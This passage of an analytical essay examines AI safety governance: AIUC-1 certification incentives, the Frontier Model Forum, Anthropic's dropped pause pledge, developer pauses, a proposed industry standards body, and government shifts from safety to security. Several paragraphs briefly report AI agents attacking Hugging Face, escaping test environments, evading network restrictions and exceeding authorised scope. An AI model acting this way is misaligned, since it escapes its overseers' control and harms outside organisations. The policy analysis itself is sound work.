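AIUC profits in more than one way from its own standard. It writes the requirements, tests the agents, decides who passes and offers insurance. Like the Cloud Security Alliance, it would lose income if too many applicants failed, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Insurance could counter this incentive, because lenient tests should lead to more claims, but it works best if AIUC bears part of the losses. If outside insurers pay all the claims, AIUC would mainly risk its reputation, and perhaps its insurance partners, by issuing a bad certificate.

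There is little independent evidence on how well the scheme works. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* concludes that the certificate's weight will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it. Most other accounts come from members, certified companies or firms that sell audit preparation. Nobody appears to have published data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

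In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, on a certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification could reduce the conflict of interest if accountants with no stake in AIUC decide who passes, though it also gives accountants a new service to sell.

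### Duties that money can satisfy

Both cases count against the idea that companies prefer security because they can't sell behavioural safety. A better distinction may be between duties that a company can meet by paying for a product, a test or some staff time while keeping its model on sale, and duties that limit development because failing them stops the model's training or release. Either kind of duty can concern security or behaviour.

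| | A company can buy compliance | Failure stops training or release |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encrypt keys; narrow an agent's permissions | Train no stronger model until its weights are safe from thieves |
| Behaviour | Filter answers about weapons; add a guardrail and retake AIUC-1's tests | Withhold a model that gives weapons instructions more than once in 1,000 tests |

Security vendors and auditors can sell products or services for every item in the left-hand column. Any duty in the right-hand column could cost a frontier developer months of sales. Neither MLCommons nor AIUC-1 has imposed such a duty on a frontier developer, though some developers have set their own release thresholds.

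The line is somewhat blurry, because a developer can also pay for more training until its model passes. Given enough time, it can meet many limits this way, but spending doesn't give it the right to release the model before then.

It would be strong evidence against this account if a developer held back a model because of an AILuminate grade, especially if the developer said so at the time and lost sales. An agreement among MLCommons' sponsors not to release any model graded Poor would also be strong evidence. An insurer could weaken the account in a similar way by refusing to cover any agent built on a particular model until its developer retrained it. The account would also look weaker if developers opposed behavioural tests that had no consequences for release. The three systems missing from the French results are a small sign of this, since their providers risked only a published grade.

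Defenders of these bodies can reply that measurement has to come first, because nobody can enforce a limit of one violation in 1,000 without an agreed definition of a violation and a reliable way to count them. AILuminate isn't yet reliable enough to enforce such a limit. Even with perfect judges, if a model gave one violating answer to 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true violation rate would run from almost zero to about 0.56 per cent. If the judges wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100, a perfectly behaved model would score 1 per cent, ten times the limit for an Excellent grade. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades.

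This is a good argument against setting a strict numerical limit now, and the work on definitions, prompts and judges would make a later limit much easier to write. Ghosh and colleagues hope the overall grade will help people decide "Should I release this system?" But the need for better measurement can't justify waiting indefinitely. MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't prove a model is safe. That is a serious drawback in a certificate, which is supposed to reassure buyers. It matters much less for a rule that holds back models with bad results, particularly if people reread the flagged answers before blocking a release.

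## The Frontier Model Forum and developers' own safety commitments

Several frontier developers have already written their own rules for holding back models with bad test results, and several compare their methods in the Frontier Model Forum. If the argument from interest is right, the companies that fund CoSAI should resist behavioural duties in this setting too. Some have, but others have delayed or withheld models and asked for laws that would bind them.

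### An organisation for developers only

Longterm Wiki dates the Forum's announcement to 26 July 2023, a year before CoSAI launched. In a joint statement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify good practice and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum focuses on severe risks to the public, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

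In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* named six members. All six have also sponsored CoSAI.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft | Founders | Founding premier sponsors |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Founders | Founding general sponsors |
| Amazon | Joined later | Founding general sponsor |
| Meta | Joined later | Premier sponsor by January 2026 |
| IBM, Intel, NVIDIA, PayPal | Not on the list | Founding premier sponsors |
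| Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, Wiz | Not on the list | Founding general sponsors |

Specialist security vendors can't join the Forum because members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Members fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on its board, so vendors have no vote there. By contrast, vendors make up a large share of CoSAI's sponsors.

The overlap in membership supports the division-of-labour explanation for the worst kinds of misuse. When CoSAI's founders excluded malware from its charter, five of them, including Amazon, already belonged to the Forum, which covers advanced cyber threats. But the Forum doesn't address most of what CoSAI leaves out. Bias and hallucinations are outside its main focus. So is an agent that deletes an accounting firm's client records, because that isn't a severe risk to public safety.

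### What members have to do

To join the Forum, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, support outside research, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. It must also show that it has safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". CoSAI has no similar requirements for its sponsors.

The criteria require companies to have a process, but they don't specify which test results should cause a delay. The membership page lists no penalty for a company that stops meeting the criteria. The Forum could reject a company that has no safety review, but a member that ignored its own review apparently wouldn't break any of the Forum's published rules.

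The Frontier Model Forum's publications mostly describe and compare what members do. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses several ways to decide when a model needs closer attention. A developer can set a threshold by the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold, based on what the model can do, is more closely related to danger than a compute threshold and easier to measure than a full estimate of risk, but it can miss how people will use the model. An outcome-based threshold starts from an intolerable result and the scenarios that could lead to it.

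The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains how a developer might test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out an "emerging industry consensus" on where the core threshold for biology should lie. This is the nearest the Forum has come to a shared behavioural standard, but it is a threshold for "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards", and each company still decides whether to release its model. The Forum has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

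### Measured against what?

The novice test needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a model ever reaches a threshold. If $p_m$ is the novices' success rate with the model and $p_0$ their success rate without it, the model's contribution is

$$U = p_m - p_0.$$

Suppose that a developer sets its threshold at 15 percentage points and that novices succeeded 10 per cent of the time before any such models existed. The developer then releases three models in turn.

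| Model | Success rate with the model | Gain over the original 10 per cent | Gain over the best model already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 30% | 20 points, over the threshold | 10 points |
| Third | 40% | 30 points, over the threshold | 10 points |

The second model triggers the safeguards if the baseline is fixed, but no model ever does if the baseline moves, even though novices have become four times as likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges this problem, which it calls "risk creep". It also gives the objection that a fixed baseline "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". The Forum left the question open and suggested that companies might harmonise their approaches.

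This is unusually direct evidence of how commercial pressure shapes a technical choice. The objection is only partly selfish, since a cautious company that falls behind may do little to reduce the total risk. But every developer can make the same objection about the others, and if all of them used moving baselines, the thresholds would not restrain any of them.

### From a threshold to a decision

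The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the general design of a developer's safety framework in 2023. A company decides in advance which risks would be too high, commits to particular safeguards at each level of risk, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

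Anthropic's rule on weapons is a good example because the company has actually applied it:

1. The threshold is a model's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons.
2. Anthropic evaluates each new model for signs of this ability.
3. If it can't rule the ability out, the model needs a set of safeguards called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the weights.
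4. Under the original policy, Anthropic would not train or release the model without the safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, at a reasonable cost to the company.

The safeguards in the third step are largely security controls. A classifier that screens answers about pathogens is the same kind of product as the filters that vendors sell against prompt injection, and protecting weights is ordinary security work. These frameworks therefore accept the security approach, but their fourth step differs from CoSAI's guidance by requiring the developer not to proceed with a model if controls are missing.

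The frameworks also cover few risks. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on its members' practices, they usually concentrate on a small number of severe and irreversible harms, and set thresholds at which development or deployment "may be paused". They offer little assurance to a customer worried about an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of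 the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government to act.

Anthropic was also writing, applying and amending its own rules. In the first year, it finished one set of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others, according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but an outside regulator might have refused some.

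Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pause pledge. It moved some of the company's earlier promises, including protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, into a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do. It also promised a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

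Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competition over safety. Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

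Anthropic's central argument was that if it paused and others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a shorter explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to find most of this persuasive. They agree that the competition problem is real and add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger a very burdensome duty. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that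 readers could easily have thought otherwise.

A harsher critic, thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He also complains that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, which the timing of the May 2025 revision somewhat supports. Williams and Freund are less severe, but they note that Anthropic will still mostly be evaluating itself, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

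The episode partly supports the argument from interest. Anthropic dropped the most burdensome duty in its policy before that duty had forced it to stop anything, and it kept the duties it could already meet. The episode also lends some support to the mature-practice explanation, because Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests was real and other developers would face it too. But vague tests don't fully explain the change. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it was unsure and could have treated a pause the same way, but it was unwilling to bear the burden alone.

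Later revisions haven't restored the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

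### Pauses without a pledge

Within months of that revision, the largest developers began to hold models back. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around the network restrictions in a training run, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models had access to tools.

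OpenAI also cancelled the release of its latest model. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of September's events, reports that the company withheld it over safety concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra and reported that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding a model because of how it behaved. It closely resembles the behavioural remedy for the accounting firm's agent, except that OpenAI had apparently not published a limit beforehand. Outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its authority, or what result would let OpenAI release it. The company was under pressure from recent attacks and the publicity around them, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do without that pressure.

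Anthropic followed on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

Smaller research projects continued during the pause and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted the next model to meet a higher standard of safety than it could yet guarantee, and it had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and compliance, with more than 100 other staff to follow. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic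 listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, so the company had the money to wait. Its shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and the essay may not have contributed to the rise.

Both companies therefore accepted costly limits that no law, consortium or published threshold seems to have forced on them. Developers do sometimes delay a model for safety, but the company decides when a voluntary pause starts and ends, and neither company has given that control to anyone else. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both now point to their own pauses when they call for stricter rules.

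### Asking for rules that bind rivals

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, had already called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators get permanent access to AI companies, that frontier developers coordinate on safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. Musk also suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release.

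OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulator, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported California's SB 813, a bill on independent checks of developers' safety practices.

In his November essay, Amodei described the law he wanted in more detail. Developers would have to assess risks before each training run and before release, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes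 relative to people". They called these limits flexible, which makes it hard to judge what OpenAI would have to stop doing.

A law with the halting power Amodei proposed would fully qualify as a behavioural commitment, and Anthropic would be among the first companies it affected. The proposal is therefore hard to explain as a wish to pass duties on to customers. It fits well with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, because a law would stop its competitors too.

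It could still be self-interested in another way. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". The former congressional staffer described the same motive to Wei and colleagues, a wish to burden competitors. The worry seems well founded for licensing and audits, which a rich company can pay for more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for a power to halt the most capable models, since small companies don't have such models.

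### SB 1047 and campaign money

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a binding rule in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers of the most expensive models from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks.

Anthropic's position was more mixed. It first asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed it that September. Two years later, Anthropic asked Congress for one of the features it had helped to weaken in the bill.

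OpenAI preferred national rules in 2024 and asked for them in 2026, so it could say that it has been consistent. But it gives up very little by preferring federal law while Congress is unlikely to pass any. Its support for a state bill such as SB 813 is better evidence that its position has changed, although a bill about independent checks would restrict it less than a ban on unsafe releases would.

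Developers are more sharply divided in their political spending. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. It says it wants a single national framework for AI, and it has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. Meta has funded its own political committees to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

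Brockman's donations make his November essay harder to interpret. He may have changed his mind after the summer's attacks, or he may want national limits and object only to state laws. The midterm elections may also have mattered. The Business Times notes that Democratic victories in November had made safety legislation more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help write it. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which has supported regulation for longer.

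### A standards body run by the companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are working on an AI standards body of their own rather than waiting for Congress. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were in talks before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the project, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and has no connection with the Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE scheme. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

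Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to base their Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The comparison is only partly apt. A US government agency supervises FINRA, and FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a developer that failed a test.

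The companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says the White House had drafted an executive order on a joint public-private body. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. So the companies didn't simply leave out federal oversight for their own benefit.

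SAFA's founders would still benefit from it, because they would choose the tests and decide which models count as frontier models. The planners don't expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could cover them once their models are capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors, particularly those with open models. But if SAFA tests only its founders' models, its standards won't solve the competition problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause pledge.

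SAFA would reveal more about the companies' intentions than the Forum has. If SAFA's founders agreed not to release any model that failed a shared test, and let an outsider decide whether a model had failed, they would accept a limit that none of them could change alone. If they agreed only on how to run and report the tests, SAFA would be closer to MLCommons.

Meta and NVIDIA have also joined the White House accord on AI, another voluntary scheme. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cites the White House as saying that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. They will also announce internal controls to "monitor the alignment of models" and stop models entering systems in unexpected ways. The accord therefore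 addresses behaviour through monitoring and audits, but its milestones include no test result that would block a release.

### How the companies differ

| Company | Limits it has accepted | Limits it has dropped or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining; wants a law allowing government to halt models | Dropped its pause pledge; sought to narrow SB 1047 |
| OpenAI | Paused training; withheld a model; wants national rules | Opposed SB 1047 |
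| Google | Published a framework; supports a standards body | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Signed the White House accord | Opposed SB 1047 and industry-wide coordination |

Anthropic has mostly accepted limits only on the condition that its rivals would face them too. The February rewrite and the November proposals both follow from the belief that one company shouldn't stop alone, though they look contradictory. The six-week delay went slightly further than this belief requires, because Anthropic's competitors were free to continue, although OpenAI had recently paused too. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it had said in advance what would make it stop again.

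OpenAI has accepted limits mainly when it could set the terms. In 2026 it did more than Anthropic to hold back a model, but only after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Its support for mandatory rules is recent and fairly general, so its response to a detailed bill would test that support better than another essay would.

Google has said less about its own restraint. Hassabis proposed a standards body in July, before the other chief executives endorsed a slowdown, and suggested that the US government should back it. Fladgate reports that Google, like Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, confirmed that some of its models had escaped test environments. But Google doesn't appear to have announced a pause comparable to the other two companies'.

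Meta fits the argument from interest best. Zuckerberg says that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace, and that each should be responsible for its own products. He has also said Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, so even Meta accepts that a model can be unfit for release, though it rejects a common rule about when to hold one back. But Meta joined CoSAI only in 2026, so its views can't explain the exclusions in a charter that others wrote in 2024.

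Microsoft and Amazon are harder to judge because, although both belong to the Forum and to CoSAI, neither is prominent in the plan for SAFA or in the public argument over slowing down. Each has as many votes on CoSAI's governing board as Anthropic or OpenAI, and both run large cloud businesses that could profit from security controls, so the opinions of the more outspoken developers aren't a reliable guide to what CoSAI's other sponsors want.

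## Governments' turn from safety to security and what companies asked for

Governments were also changing how they described AI risk. In 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States each removed "safety" from the name of the public institute that tests AI models. The dates mostly do not fit the explanation that officials turned to security first and companies followed to make their guidance match official language. Neither government meant quite the same thing by "security" as CoSAI does, which also weakens that explanation.

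### The order of events

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google publishes its Secure AI Framework | A frontier developer |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | US government |
| November 2023 | The UK launches its AI Safety Institute; the US announces an AI Safety Institute Consortium | Both governments |
| December 2023 | The Cloud Security Alliance launches its AI Safety Initiative | A consortium, with companies and a US agency |
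| July 2024 | CoSAI launches | A consortium |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | UK government |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government |
| 29 May 2026 | The US consortium becomes the NIST AI Consortium | US government |

CoSAI's founders settled their charter seven months before Britain renamed its AI safety institute and more than ten months before the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name, so neither change can have caused the charter's wording. The wording also differed from official language at the time. Both governments had a "safety institute" in July 2024, and a consortium that wanted to please officials could have used the word, as the Cloud Security Alliance had done the previous December.

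But officials had asked for security well before they renamed anything. Biden's order had both "safe" and "secure" in its title. Three days later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for the US government, announced its consortium. In the notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST promised work on secure development practices for generative AI. A weaker form of the government-pressure explanation is therefore still possible, in which officials' general interest in security encouraged CoSAI's founders, even though the new names came too late to do so. Google's framework is harder to explain this way, because Google published it more than four months before the order.

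The dates also don't show that the companies' security work led governments to drop "safety". Governments and companies could both have responded to the same political change. The National recalls that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said "hinders AI innovation". A company could have guessed from this that "safety" would soon be unwelcome in Washington. But Anthropic's security chief spoke of safe AI at CoSAI's launch, which would be odd if the company was trying to avoid the term.

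### What the British government kept

Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable fraud and child sexual abuse.

Many of these harms don't require an attack on the AI system. If a model gives a paying user workable instructions for a weapon, the British institute would treat that as a security problem. CoSAI's charter excludes the closest case it lists, a model that writes malware for its user. So "security" in the institute's name means national security and crime prevention, while in CoSAI's it mostly means protecting AI systems and the organisations that run them.

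The government also continued to pay attention to unintended behaviour. On the day of Kyle's letter, it warned Parliament that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. It called the institute critical to dealing with such risks.

The institute gave up some subjects. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes a government press release saying that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* notes that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. But it also quotes Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". He could be right if the institute had done little on bias, in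 which case the exclusion mainly clarified what the institute would not do.

CoSAI had excluded bias seven months earlier, which is the closest match between the two bodies. But Kyle's reasons concerned weapons and crime, and none depended on a consortium's guidance.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time, covering the use of AI in public services and scientific research. In the press release from Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), Anthropic promised to keep working with the institute on evaluating AI "to ensure secure deployment". A company that hopes to sell its assistant to a government has good reason to adopt that government's vocabulary, so some of the influence may have gone from ministers to Anthropic.

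### The American centre

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave quite different reasons for turning the American institute into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called the language somewhat contradictory, since the centre would hold AI systems to national security standards without letting them limit innovators. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him describing the centre as somewhere "people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards".

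The new name included neither "safety" nor "security", but security appears throughout the centre's list of tasks. The centre would help write guidelines for securing AI systems and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. It clearly covers a Chinese model that secretly works against its user, but it is unclear whether it covers an American model that does the same.

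Lutnick also told the centre to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same office therefore tests companies' products and defends the companies abroad. This assignment is a better sign of sympathy for developers than the loss of the word "safety", though an administration that dislikes foreign regulation for its own reasons could equally have made it.

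The testing continued. Writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties and from industry groups. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets the government examine what a model can do without the controls that a security-framed standard would recommend. But the agreements are voluntary, and NIST said they would lead to "voluntary product improvements".

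Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were costly limits from a government that had dropped "safety" and promised not to restrict innovators. Developers who hoped that talking about security would spare them such limits would have been disappointed. According to Transformer, the centre had little to do with the decisions, and the block on Anthropic's models resulted from competition for influence among senior officials and several business leaders. That decision therefore gave other developers no standard for predicting whether the government would block their models.

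The centre has also had trouble keeping its independence and its staff. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). NIST's list of recent news includes guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, a subject that matters because developers, rather than their customers, run most of the training.

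A further renaming shows that a new name is weak evidence of a change in an agency's work. In late September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defined the new term to cover the same technologies. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its list of tasks is almost word-for-word the same.

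### The consortium's members

The US consortium resembles CoSAI more than either institute does, because companies join it and do part of the work, but a government agency runs it. Its first member list, which NIST published in 2024, includes 10 of the 14 companies that founded CoSAI later that year.

| Group | On the consortium's first list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's founding sponsors | Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Cohere, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI | Chainguard, GenLab, PayPal, Wiz |
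| Other bodies that write AI guidance or tests | Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons, OWASP, Partnership on AI | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Specialist security vendors | CrowdStrike, Cranium AI and Robust Intelligence, among others | Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro, Zscaler |

The list is also much more varied than CoSAI's. It includes research groups that study dangerous model behaviour, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It also includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium started with about 200 partners and grew to about 280.

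Ten of CoSAI's founders had therefore already joined a body whose subjects included safety and fairness, which is slight evidence against the idea that they avoided forums on model behaviour. Under the division-of-labour explanation, the consortium is also another body that could have handled what CoSAI left out. But membership restricted the companies little, since the consortium asked for expertise, data, models or products and didn't require members to change what they released.

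What members did in NIST's AI consortium is mostly unknown. FedScoop notes that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits members to a set statement about their participation. Members must also send NIST any opinion articles for clearance. A company could therefore have argued inside the consortium for or against work on model behaviour without outsiders finding out.

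### What changed in the consortium's aims

When NIST renamed the consortium, it kept much of the wording of its 2023 notice but deleted some words. In both notices, it promises a "new measurement science". The purpose of this science was to promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in the 2023 notice, but "the development and use of AI" in the notice of 29 May (NIST, 2026).

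| | Notice of November 2023 | Notice of May 2026 and later pages |
|---|---|---|
| Political basis | Biden's order of October 2023 | Trump's order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan of July 2025, along with a law of 2020 |
| Emphasis | Safe and trustworthy AI, including tests of potentially harmful capabilities | Measurement, innovation and adoption |
| Expertise found only on this list | AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods | Security vulnerabilities |
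| Expertise on both lists | Governance, testing, explainability, workforce skills and others | The same |

The consortium's joining page, which NIST last updated in October 2026, lists 11 kinds of expertise, compared with 17 in 2023. NIST removed seven and added one, possibly over more than one update.

The consortium's new name, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, drops "safety" without adding "security". Security did replace safety in less visible places. The statement that members may make about their work now refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and NIST's answers to frequently asked questions list security alongside measurement, standards, innovation, investment and adoption. The government would probably have given security more prominence if it had wanted to turn the consortium into a security body.

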